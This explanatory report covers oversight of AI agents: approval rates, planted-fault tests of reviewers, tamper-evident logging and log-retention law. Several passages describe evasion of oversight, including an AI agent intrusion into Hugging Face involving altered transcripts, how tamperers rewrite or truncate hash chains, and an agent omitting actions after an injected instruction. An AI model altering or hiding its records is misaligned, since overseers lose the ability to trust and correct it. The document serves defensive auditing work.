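The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone is no cause for alarm. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command, though some of these rejections may be requests for a different approach.

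Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the difference, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

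These results call for caution because the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the experiment to support a new default in which an automatic classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is so low that treating an approval as evidence of review without a further check would be unwise. Under the new default, a log should also state whether a person or a classifier approved each action. Otherwise an auditor may attribute thousands of the classifier's decisions to a person.

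Many experienced users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only when necessary. This is plausible, but the data can't show whether anyone was watching the turns that ran without interruption. A log that records a decision not to act has the same limit, because evidence that a window was open on someone's screen doesn't prove that they were looking at it.

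Users don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32%, found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%, and had already got enough help in 7%. A record of the stop without the reason would not distinguish these cases.

### Overrides of clinical alerts

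In hospitals, doctors usually override software alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates between 49% and 96%, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

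A user who approves nearly every request from a coding agent and a doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may both be in the habit of clicking whatever lets them keep working. False alarms probably strengthen this habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the ones that matter.

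Neither a high override rate nor a high approval rate proves that overseers were careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists other explanations for overrides, such as a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. Override rates also vary widely with the setting. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that staff overrode 4% of one kind of painkiller alert in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

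The type of alert makes an even greater difference. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. More serious problems tend to get stronger alerts, so alert strength isn't the only cause. Still, anyone comparing two reviewers needs to know which types of alert each received.

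### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 refund proposals, of which 50 are faulty, and two employees independently review them all. Each rejects 30. The first employee reads the orders, and 20 of the 30 rejected proposals are faulty. The second rejects proposals at random. Since 5% of all proposals are faulty, on average 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of the second employee's rejections will be faulty.

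| | First employee | Second employee (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Faulty proposals rejected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1.5 of 50 (3%) |
| Correct proposals rejected | 10 | 28.5 |
| Faulty proposals approved | 30 | 48.5 |

The first employee catches about 13 times as many faults, but both have the same approval rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which employee is better. If the shop knew that 50 proposals were faulty, it could at least work out that neither employee had caught more than 30 of them. But the shop needs reviewers because it doesn't already know which proposals are faulty.

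### Better measures of review quality

The most direct test is to plant faulty proposals among the real ones and have software block the payment if an employee approves one. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way. Because the shop knows which proposals it planted, it can calculate the share that each employee catches. Each employee has to review a reasonably large number of them, however. An employee who catches 8 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. Twenty faults are enough to distinguish the two employees above but not to rank two fairly careful ones.

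Planted faults also need to resemble real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. If the shop planted only absurd refunds, its employees would appear better at catching errors than they are.

The same test can show that the screen leaves out information employees need. If the shop planted copies of the $340 refund and every employee approved them, it would make sense to add the item's price to the screen.

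On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Johann Laux, who researches human oversight there, made a similar point about training. He said that a company has to test its overseers after instructing them to find out whether the instructions work, because ticking a box shows only that it gave them. Laux added that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

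A second method is to have someone else review a random sample of decisions, with the full order on the screen and the original decision hidden. This estimates how many real faults get through, which planted cases can't do. It is less useful for comparing employees. Among 100 approved refunds from each employee, the reviewer would find about three faulty ones from the first and five from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Re-checking all of the rejections would show the difference between them much more clearly, because 20 of the first employee's 30 rejections were justified, compared with one or two of the second's.

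An AI model can do the second review more cheaply. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The model found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic classifier. But all these sessions had already triggered a safety flag, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The shop should draw its own random sample and have a person check some of the model's grades.

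To measure automation bias, the shop could ask employees to enter the refund they think is correct before they see the agent's proposal. It could then count how often a wrong proposal replaces a correct first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes this kind of measure. The extra step slows the work, so it suits an occasional test better than daily use.

Decision time is the easiest measure to collect, since the software already records it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of faults caught ranging from 8% to 75%. The shop should therefore compare the time spent on a decision with the time spent on others of similar difficulty. Four seconds may be enough for an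 order with one item, but it is too short to check which of several items a customer returned.

Decision time is most useful for finding approvals that were too quick to have involved any checking, which a second person can then review. Fast work isn't always careless, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new screen for reviewing an agent's work that helped people find errors faster, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. A slow decision may also just mean that the employee took a break.

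### Surveillance and needless rejections

Employees might reasonably object that this is workplace surveillance. A system that times people's every decision and secretly tests them could make them anxious, and a manager could use it to discipline staff for faults in the software.

The shop can answer part of this objection by collecting less. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements, heart rate and breathing, and none of these reliably showed who would catch a fault. Keystrokes could mislead a manager, because participants who caught the faults spent a larger share of their time not typing. So the shop has no good reason to film its employees or count their keystrokes. It can tell them in advance that it plants test cases, without saying which ones, and report the results by screen or by team unless someone needs training.

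A detailed record can also protect employees. Laux mentions the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a technology's failure. If the record contains only a name and an approval, the employee who approved the $340 looks negligent. What the screen showed is the best evidence in their defence. Hospitals have likewise found faults in their alerts by looking at overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, one alert meant for doctors admitting patients also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record.

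These replies only partly answer the objection. Data the shop collects to improve a screen can still help a manager decide whom to dismiss, and a promise not to use it that way protects staff only if the manager keeps it.

The other worry is that employees who know the shop is counting missed faults will reject too much. An employee who rejected all 1,000 proposals would catch every fault but anger 950 customers by rejecting correct proposals. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of error-catching must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Yan reports both measures. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

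When faults are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can block more correct decisions than faulty ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, an employee who reviewed the shop's 1,000 proposals would stop 22 of the 50 faulty refunds and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a needless rejection only delays a refund by an hour while a manager looks at it, the shop may accept 95 of them to prevent 22 overpayments of $300. The shop probably won't accept them if each one sends a customer to a competitor.

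## Protecting records against alteration and gaps

The shop's record of step 4 shows that the approval took four seconds, on a screen that did not show the returned item's price. A manager who expects an audit has a motive to make that entry look better. If the entry is stored in an ordinary database, one command can change it without leaving a trace.

Intruders and accidents can threaten a record, as can operators like the shop. An intruder, which can be an AI agent, may want to hide a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that involved altered transcripts. A system can also lose entries when a database crashes or when events arrive faster than the software can store them. Known methods can detect changed and deleted entries fairly easily, but entries that the software never wrote are much harder to detect.

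### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. However, an administrator can often turn this restriction off, or copy the log to a new database and omit entries. Write-once hardware is harder to bypass.

A hash chain makes changes detectable wherever the log is stored. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

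h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. With the invented values from the refund record, the last three entries give:

```
h3 = H(9f2c... ‖ agent proposes 340 USD)        = 41ab...
h4 = H(41ab... ‖ employee-118 approves, 4 s)    = c07e...
h5 = H(c07e... ‖ shop pays 340 USD)             = 5d90...
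```

Suppose the manager edits the approval entry to claim that the employee opened the order. The edit changes the entry's fingerprint from c07e... to, say, 7b13..., but the payment entry still refers to c07e..., so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

The manager can fix this by recomputing every later fingerprint. The chain is then consistent, but it ends in, say, a2f6... instead of 5d90... *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a Python library for such logs, reports about 22 microseconds per chained event, so a tamperer could redo a million entries in under half a minute.

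Deleting the newest entries is even easier to hide, because the remaining ones still fit together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the log's checks caught every changed entry but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how many entries there should be.

### Signatures

A digital signature stops people who lack a secret key from rebuilding the chain. The recorder signs each entry with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The manager could still compute 7b13... but could not sign it. Signing is fast. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured about 0.02 milliseconds to sign a message with Ed25519, a common method, and 0.07 milliseconds to check the signature.

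Signatures do not protect a log against whoever holds the key, usually the operator. The shop's own management could rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old, unprotected log today also can't certify that nobody altered it earlier.

They rank the protections in four levels:

- *Level 0:* no protection.
- *Level 1:* append-only storage.
- *Level 2:* a hash chain.
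- *Level 3:* signatures on entries or batches of entries.

Only two of the approaches the researchers surveyed made changes detectable. Their own program, Aegis, reaches level 3 with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

A higher level isn't always safer. The manager could rewrite a level 2 chain in an ordinary database, but not a level 1 log on write-once hardware. Level 3 also includes both logs that only the operator can vouch for and logs whose fingerprints an outsider holds.

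### Merkle trees

A chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single entry. To link the approval to the chain's latest fingerprint, the shop would have to hand over every later entry, most of them about other customers.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check that a log contains an entry without receiving the other entries. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For example, a tree might have four entries: search result, proposal, approval and payment. To prove that the approval is in the tree, the shop supplies the approval, the hash of the payment and the combined hash of the search result and proposal. The auditor hashes the approval, joins the result with the payment's hash and hashes again, then joins the combined hash of the other pair with that result and hashes once more. If the final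 hash equals the root, the approval was in the tree.

A proof for one entry in a log of four takes two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of about a million entries (2^20, or 1,048,576), the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

### Depositing fingerprints with an outside party

The shop can protect its log against its own management by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control. Suppose that at the end of the day its auditor receives the fingerprint 5d90... and the number of entries. The manager can still rewrite the approval, but the new chain will have a2f6... at that position. If the manager shortens the chain, it will have no entry there. The auditor can detect either change by comparing the chain with the values received, which requires no customer data.

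An open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, *halo-record*, works this way. A vendor runs the recorder inside its AI agent, and the customer verifies the log. The recorder writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line includes the previous line's hash, except the first, which has 64 zeros. The recorder stores hashes of the inputs and a redacted summary instead of the raw inputs. The customer can recompute the whole chain without a secret key or the vendor's permission.

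The chain alone does not justify the project page's description of the result as an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". As the same page explains, an operator can delete "the bad day" and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. The package therefore has an optional "witness", an outside party that stores the number of records and the latest hash. A witness that the vendor runs gives the customer no extra assurance.

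Kuan has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, but the argument is sound whoever provides the service. Few companies have tested the idea in real disputes. Kuan told Zorz (2026, *Halo-record*) that the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. There is also no settled common format, though *The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) is an early proposal for one, in which witnesses countersign an agent's log.

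The outside party could be a timestamping service, a public append-only log or a blockchain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that can agree on one. The shop and its auditor can agree on one, so they have little reason to use a blockchain.

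### Results from Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that chains events together, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 of them, and stores a hash based on each tree's root on a blockchain. Each event has eight fields, including the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, what ran and what changed. They simulated an agent's log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions.

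| Attack | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that changes were detected at nine of the ten positions, so it isn't an estimate of how often real tampering would succeed. The miss was the log's last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. A tamperer who knew this would choose that position. The Merkle trees detected the change there because the prototype had already stored the hashes of the original entries. An intruder who controls the machine could replace those hashes too, and the researchers note that detecting deletions from the end of the log then requires a copy stored elsewhere.

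In the last attack, an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each party. Each version is internally consistent, so neither party can detect the deception without a fingerprint of the log stored elsewhere.

The full system used 512 bytes of storage and about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for ordinary logging. At the fees the researchers assumed, deposits for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

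An operator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of records exposed. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds for about $23. A daily deposit is probably enough for a company worried that a manager might alter records before an audit.

The named fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for a particular policy check, a text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one. Any log with named fields would have this advantage, even without cryptography.

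### Intruders and overloaded systems

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who takes full control of a computer and then edits its log to hide the break-in. The paper's system, Nitro, records the requests that programs make to the Linux operating system, such as opening a file. It computes a short code for each entry from the content and a secret key, then derives a new key and overwrites the old one. An intruder who gains control a moment later finds only the new key, so they can't produce valid codes if they change the entries about the break-in. The auditor can use the starting key to derive all the later keys and check the log.

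Nitro combines the codes into a running total and occasionally stores an encrypted copy of it, which helps the auditor find where an alteration begins. The encryption prevents an attack that was possible on an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored its codes in readable form. An intruder could delete the newest entries and put back the older code that matched the shorter log.

The researchers ran two attacks from earlier research against Nitro, 20 times each. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries.

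They also found that tamper-evident systems can lose most of their entries even without an attacker. Under seven heavy workloads, an earlier system called QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data because the underlying Linux software discards entries when it is overloaded. Nitro lost at most about 2%, and its overhead was 10 to 25 times lower. An existing fast logger with Nitro's cryptography added still lost between 10% and 52%. A company that adds hash chains to an existing log should therefore test how many entries the log loses during its busiest hour.

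Nitro suits a company's own security team better than its customers, because anyone with the key to check the codes can also forge them. The shop would also have to be careful with Nitro-R, a faster variant that discards an entry if an identical one arrived within the past second. Two identical payments in one second may be the fault an auditor is looking for. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial platforms.

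### Entries lost in a crash

A crash can also remove entries without breaking the chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The chain still verifies because the crash only shortened it, but the refund has no record.

To prevent this, Shaw tested a system that saves its decision on each tool call to disk before letting the agent proceed. If the system can't save the decision, the agent can't proceed. In 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected or overloaded parts of the system while test software sent 155,946 requests and kept its own list of the answers. Every decision the test software received was in the chain exactly once.

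Shaw also ran a weaker version that confirmed decisions before they were safely on disk. It lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only because the test software had kept a separate list.

Saving the record first has a smaller drawback, since an entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the action happened. The system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software and 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. The shop's log avoids this confusion because it has separate entries for the approval and the payment.

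Waiting for the disk to save a record takes far longer than hashing it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that checks an action and seals its record in about 2.7 milliseconds. Shaw cites another prototype that handled 27,193 requests per second when it saved records in batches, but only about 242 when it saved each one separately. Shaw's own system, running on a laptop, handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation and returned 99% of answers within half a second. The difference in speed would matter to a large payment company but not to a shop that issues a few refunds a minute.

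The shop also has to decide what the agent does when the log is unavailable. For refunds, the agent should wait, since a customer can get the money an hour later. For order searches, it could carry on and leave a marker showing that an action ran without a normal record. In the product Shaw tested, the agent carries on by default, so a company that wants it to wait has to change the setting.

### Unaltered, true and complete

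Hashes, signatures and deposits can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If employee-118 had left the computer unlocked and a colleague had clicked "approve", the record would name the wrong person and its hash would still verify.

A log can also be unaltered and accurate but incomplete. Suppose the agent's first payment request had timed out and the agent had tried again, but the software had logged only the second attempt. Every entry would be accurate, but an auditor would have no reason to check whether the customer had received $340 twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot detect an action that bypasses it.

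One remedy is to have a separate program record the agent's actions. An agent that writes its own log may leave out an action by mistake, or because a customer's message contained a malicious instruction to do so. The shop can put the separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and the payment service. Only the gateway has the payment password, and it records each request before passing it on, so the agent can't pay without creating an entry. The agent also has no access to the log. Employees who issue refunds directly on the payment service's website still bypass the gateway, so the shop would have to block that route or record those refunds separately.

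A gateway that also enforces rules will sometimes stop legitimate work. In a test by Nian and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

An outsider still has to trust that the company is running the gateway it describes. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using hardware that can prove which program is running, though they haven't built this.

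Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries, but only if the program that creates the entries assigns the numbers. If the log numbers entries as they arrive, an entry that never arrives leaves no gap. If the payment service numbers payments as it makes them, and the log contains payments 811 and 813 but not 812, the shop knows that 812 is missing. A missing final entry leaves no gap, so the shop also needs the payment service's latest number.

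The best way to check that a log is complete is to compare it with a record that someone else keeps. Suppose a bank's ledger lists 212 refunds from a shop in March and the shop's log lists 211. The shop can find the missing entry by matching refund numbers. If a refund appears in the log but not in the ledger, it may have failed, or the entry may be false. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents, which would deliberately crash parts of the system and then calculate what share of the calls that reached the receiving service have a matching log entry. The target is 100%, but the test has not yet been run.

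The bank's ledger would confirm that the shop paid $340 for the original refund, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake because it has the same wrong amount as the log. The warehouse's record of a single returned item would reveal it. The shop should therefore choose independent records according to what it wants to check. Some events, such as an agent reading a customer's address, may leave no trace outside the shop's own systems, and for these the shop depends on the gateway.

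### Recovering information when logs are missing

Investigators sometimes have to work without a complete log. According to Kuan, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs after the July intrusion, which involved about 17,600 actions over five days. In other cases, someone copies an agent's text into an email or report without including the log.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell which of several agents wrote each part of a text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment. The method uses a different secret key for each agent to shift these choices slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys scores short stretches of text against each agent's pattern and looks for places where the best match changes.

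In experiments with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the right agent. The researchers also tested it on records of failed runs with all the agents' names removed. Using the recovered names, they identified the agent responsible for the failure in only about 22% to 24% of cases. This is much better than the 0% to 4% that other methods achieved, but far too unreliable to assign blame.

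The operator also has to build the patterns into every agent beforehand, and the experiments assume that the agents cooperate. The method would be of little use to the shop, which has one agent and already knows who wrote the proposal.

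## Setting retention, privacy and access rules

If the shop kept every log in full, it would never have to reconstruct missing ones, but full logs also create risks. The transcript of the $340 refund contains any personal details the customer gave, along with the agent's instructions, which the provider may regard as a trade secret. A badly written tool call can also copy the payment service's password into the log. An intruder who steals the log gets all of this, and the other side in a lawsuit can ask a court for it.

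Early deletion reduces these risks but can destroy evidence before anyone needs it. The shop paid the refund on 2 March 2026. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days, it will delete this one on 1 April, probably before the overpayment shows up in the first quarter's accounts.

### The AI Act's six-month minimum

Article 19 of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the automatic logs mandated by Article 12 for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains in its guide to record-keeping.

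The provider's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control. If a company runs a high-risk system on its own servers, the provider may not hold any of the logs, and the company has to keep them itself.

Six months may be too short for some purposes. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants would be unwise to delete the logs while a rejected applicant can still sue. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

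These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

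### The GDPR's limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It would cover the shop's logs if the shop sold to people in the EU. Article 5 limits the purpose, quantity and storage time of personal data:

- *Purpose:* a company must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways. If the shop keeps transcripts to investigate faults, it can't simply hand them to its marketing team.
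- *Quantity:* the data must be limited to what the purpose requires. An engineer who is investigating a wrong amount rarely needs the customer's address.
- *Storage time:* a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

The GDPR limits retention to as long as the purpose requires but doesn't specify a number of days, so the shop has to choose a period and be able to justify it. The shop can justify a period on the grounds that customers and accountants usually report wrong refunds within four months, but not on the grounds that it might need the records one day.

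Replacing the customer's name with "C-2087" makes a leak less harmful, but the GDPR still applies to the log because the shop can look up who C-2087 is. The employee's name and four-second decision time are personal data too.

The GDPR and the six-month minimum conflict less than they seem to. A legal duty to keep data is a lawful reason for keeping it, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Deciding how much each log should contain is harder. A duty to keep event logs for six months doesn't justify storing full conversations if shorter entries would do.

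### Older rules in finance

Financial firms have had to keep records for much longer. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, investment firms keep recordings of calls and messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. Article 19(2) of the AI Act tells financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep some of those logs for years.

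The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep many records for three or six years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Brokers once had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could alter. Since 2023, they have been allowed to use instead a system that logs every change and deletion and can recreate the original.

The requirement for easy access is worth copying, because a company can keep a log for years in a form that nobody can search. This became an issue in the largest court dispute over AI logs so far.

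### The ChatGPT logs in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles for users.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separately store all output logs it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order covered chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a right under privacy laws to have erased.

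OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had deleted could not make much difference, and that the order ignored users' privacy on the basis of speculation. The court's order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), set out these arguments but left the preservation order in place. The privacy argument is strong, since almost none of these users had anything to do with the lawsuit. The volume argument is weaker, because deleted chats may differ from the rest. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall, for example, may be more likely than other users to delete the chat.

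The duty to preserve new logs lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September and excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI still had to keep the other logs it had already set aside, and new ones from listed accounts. OpenAI wrote in an update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

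The two sides also disagreed over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million and provisionally accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations in the sample had nothing to do with the publishers' claims.

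Even if that figure is right, up to 2,000 conversations could be relevant. The publishers also had a reason to want the others, since calculating how often ChatGPT reproduced articles requires knowing how many conversations were in the sample. And a search by OpenAI would find only conversations that matched its search terms.

Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order protecting confidential material.

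OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or about 950 per conversation. The judge called the data "unusable", according to a July 2026 motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times and the Daily News. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

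The motion contains more serious allegations, and it presents only the publishers' side. They allege that OpenAI:

- continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order
- replaced more than a million conversations chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error
- compressed tens of billions of chats, which made them unsearchable
- told the court that it couldn't search its logs for the publishers' content, although it had built tools to search large sets of conversations.

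The replacements kept the sample at 20 million, but they could still have biased it if the deleted chats were unusual. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

OpenAI rejects the allegations. In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company accuses the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case and defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent. In March, the judge had postponed a decision on an earlier sanctions request and ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

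The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was still undecided on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a timeline whose entries OpenAI selects, lists court orders from August and October 2026 but no ruling on sanctions.

Companies that use AI but don't build it can face the same duty to preserve logs. OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. In US federal courts, the duty can begin before a lawsuit is filed, once a company should know that the evidence may be relevant to one. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. If customer C-2087 threatened to sue, the shop could keep that customer's logs and continue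 deleting everyone else's.

### What model suppliers keep

If the shop's agent calls a model through another company's programming interface (API), that company may hold a second copy of the conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it removed API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law required it to keep them, and that it removed ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement could use versions of the API that never stored inputs or outputs, so the preservation order didn't affect them.

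Other suppliers set different periods. According to its 2025 documentation, Google kept Gemini API prompts for 55 days to detect abuse. Under its consumer terms that year, Anthropic could keep chats for five years if users let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Suppliers revise these terms often, so the shop should check its own contract and save a dated copy.

Both API periods are much shorter than the AI Act's six-month minimum, so a company with a high-risk system can't rely on the supplier's copy to meet it. With a zero-retention agreement, the company's own log may be the only record of what the model received and wrote. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone else who handles the data, such as a monitoring software vendor.

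### When to redact

Software can redact a log before storing it or each time someone opens it. If a password is removed before storage, no intruder can steal it from the log and no court can order the shop to hand it over. But mistakes made at that stage are permanent. A filter that replaced every number in the refund transcript would remove the $40 and the $340 along with the customer's card number.

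If the shop redacts records only when someone reads them, it keeps the originals and can correct a filter that removes too much. OpenAI could supply a more readable sample within six weeks because it still had the underlying conversations. But the originals remain exposed to theft and court orders.

The shop should remove passwords and card numbers before storage, since engineers almost never need them to find a fault. It can store names and addresses but hide them when staff read the logs, because these details occasionally matter, for example if the agent confused two customers with the same surname. Replacing a name with a consistent label such as "customer A" often leaves enough information to follow the conversation. The shop should also test the filter on sample transcripts and count the secrets it misses and the useful details it removes.

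### Separate stores and deletable text

The shop can keep the full text of conversations in one store and the metadata, such as times, amounts, versions and approvals, in another. Answering most questions about approvals then requires only the metadata. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail can hold hashes in place of full text. They also suggest that companies exchange signed references to entries in each other's logs. The shop's auditor could then confirm which model version the provider supplied without seeing the provider's training data.

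Separate stores also solve a problem with hash chains. If the chain includes the transcript itself, deleting the transcript breaks the chain. The shop can instead put only a fingerprint of the transcript in the chain:

c = H(s ‖ t)

Here t is the transcript, s is a long random value stored with it, and H is the hash function. When the shop deletes t and s, the chain still verifies because c stays in it. An auditor can see that a transcript existed at that point but can't read it.

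The random value matters because short texts are easy to guess from their hashes. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts from $0.01 to $1,000.00, so anyone with a hash made without the random value could try them all within seconds.

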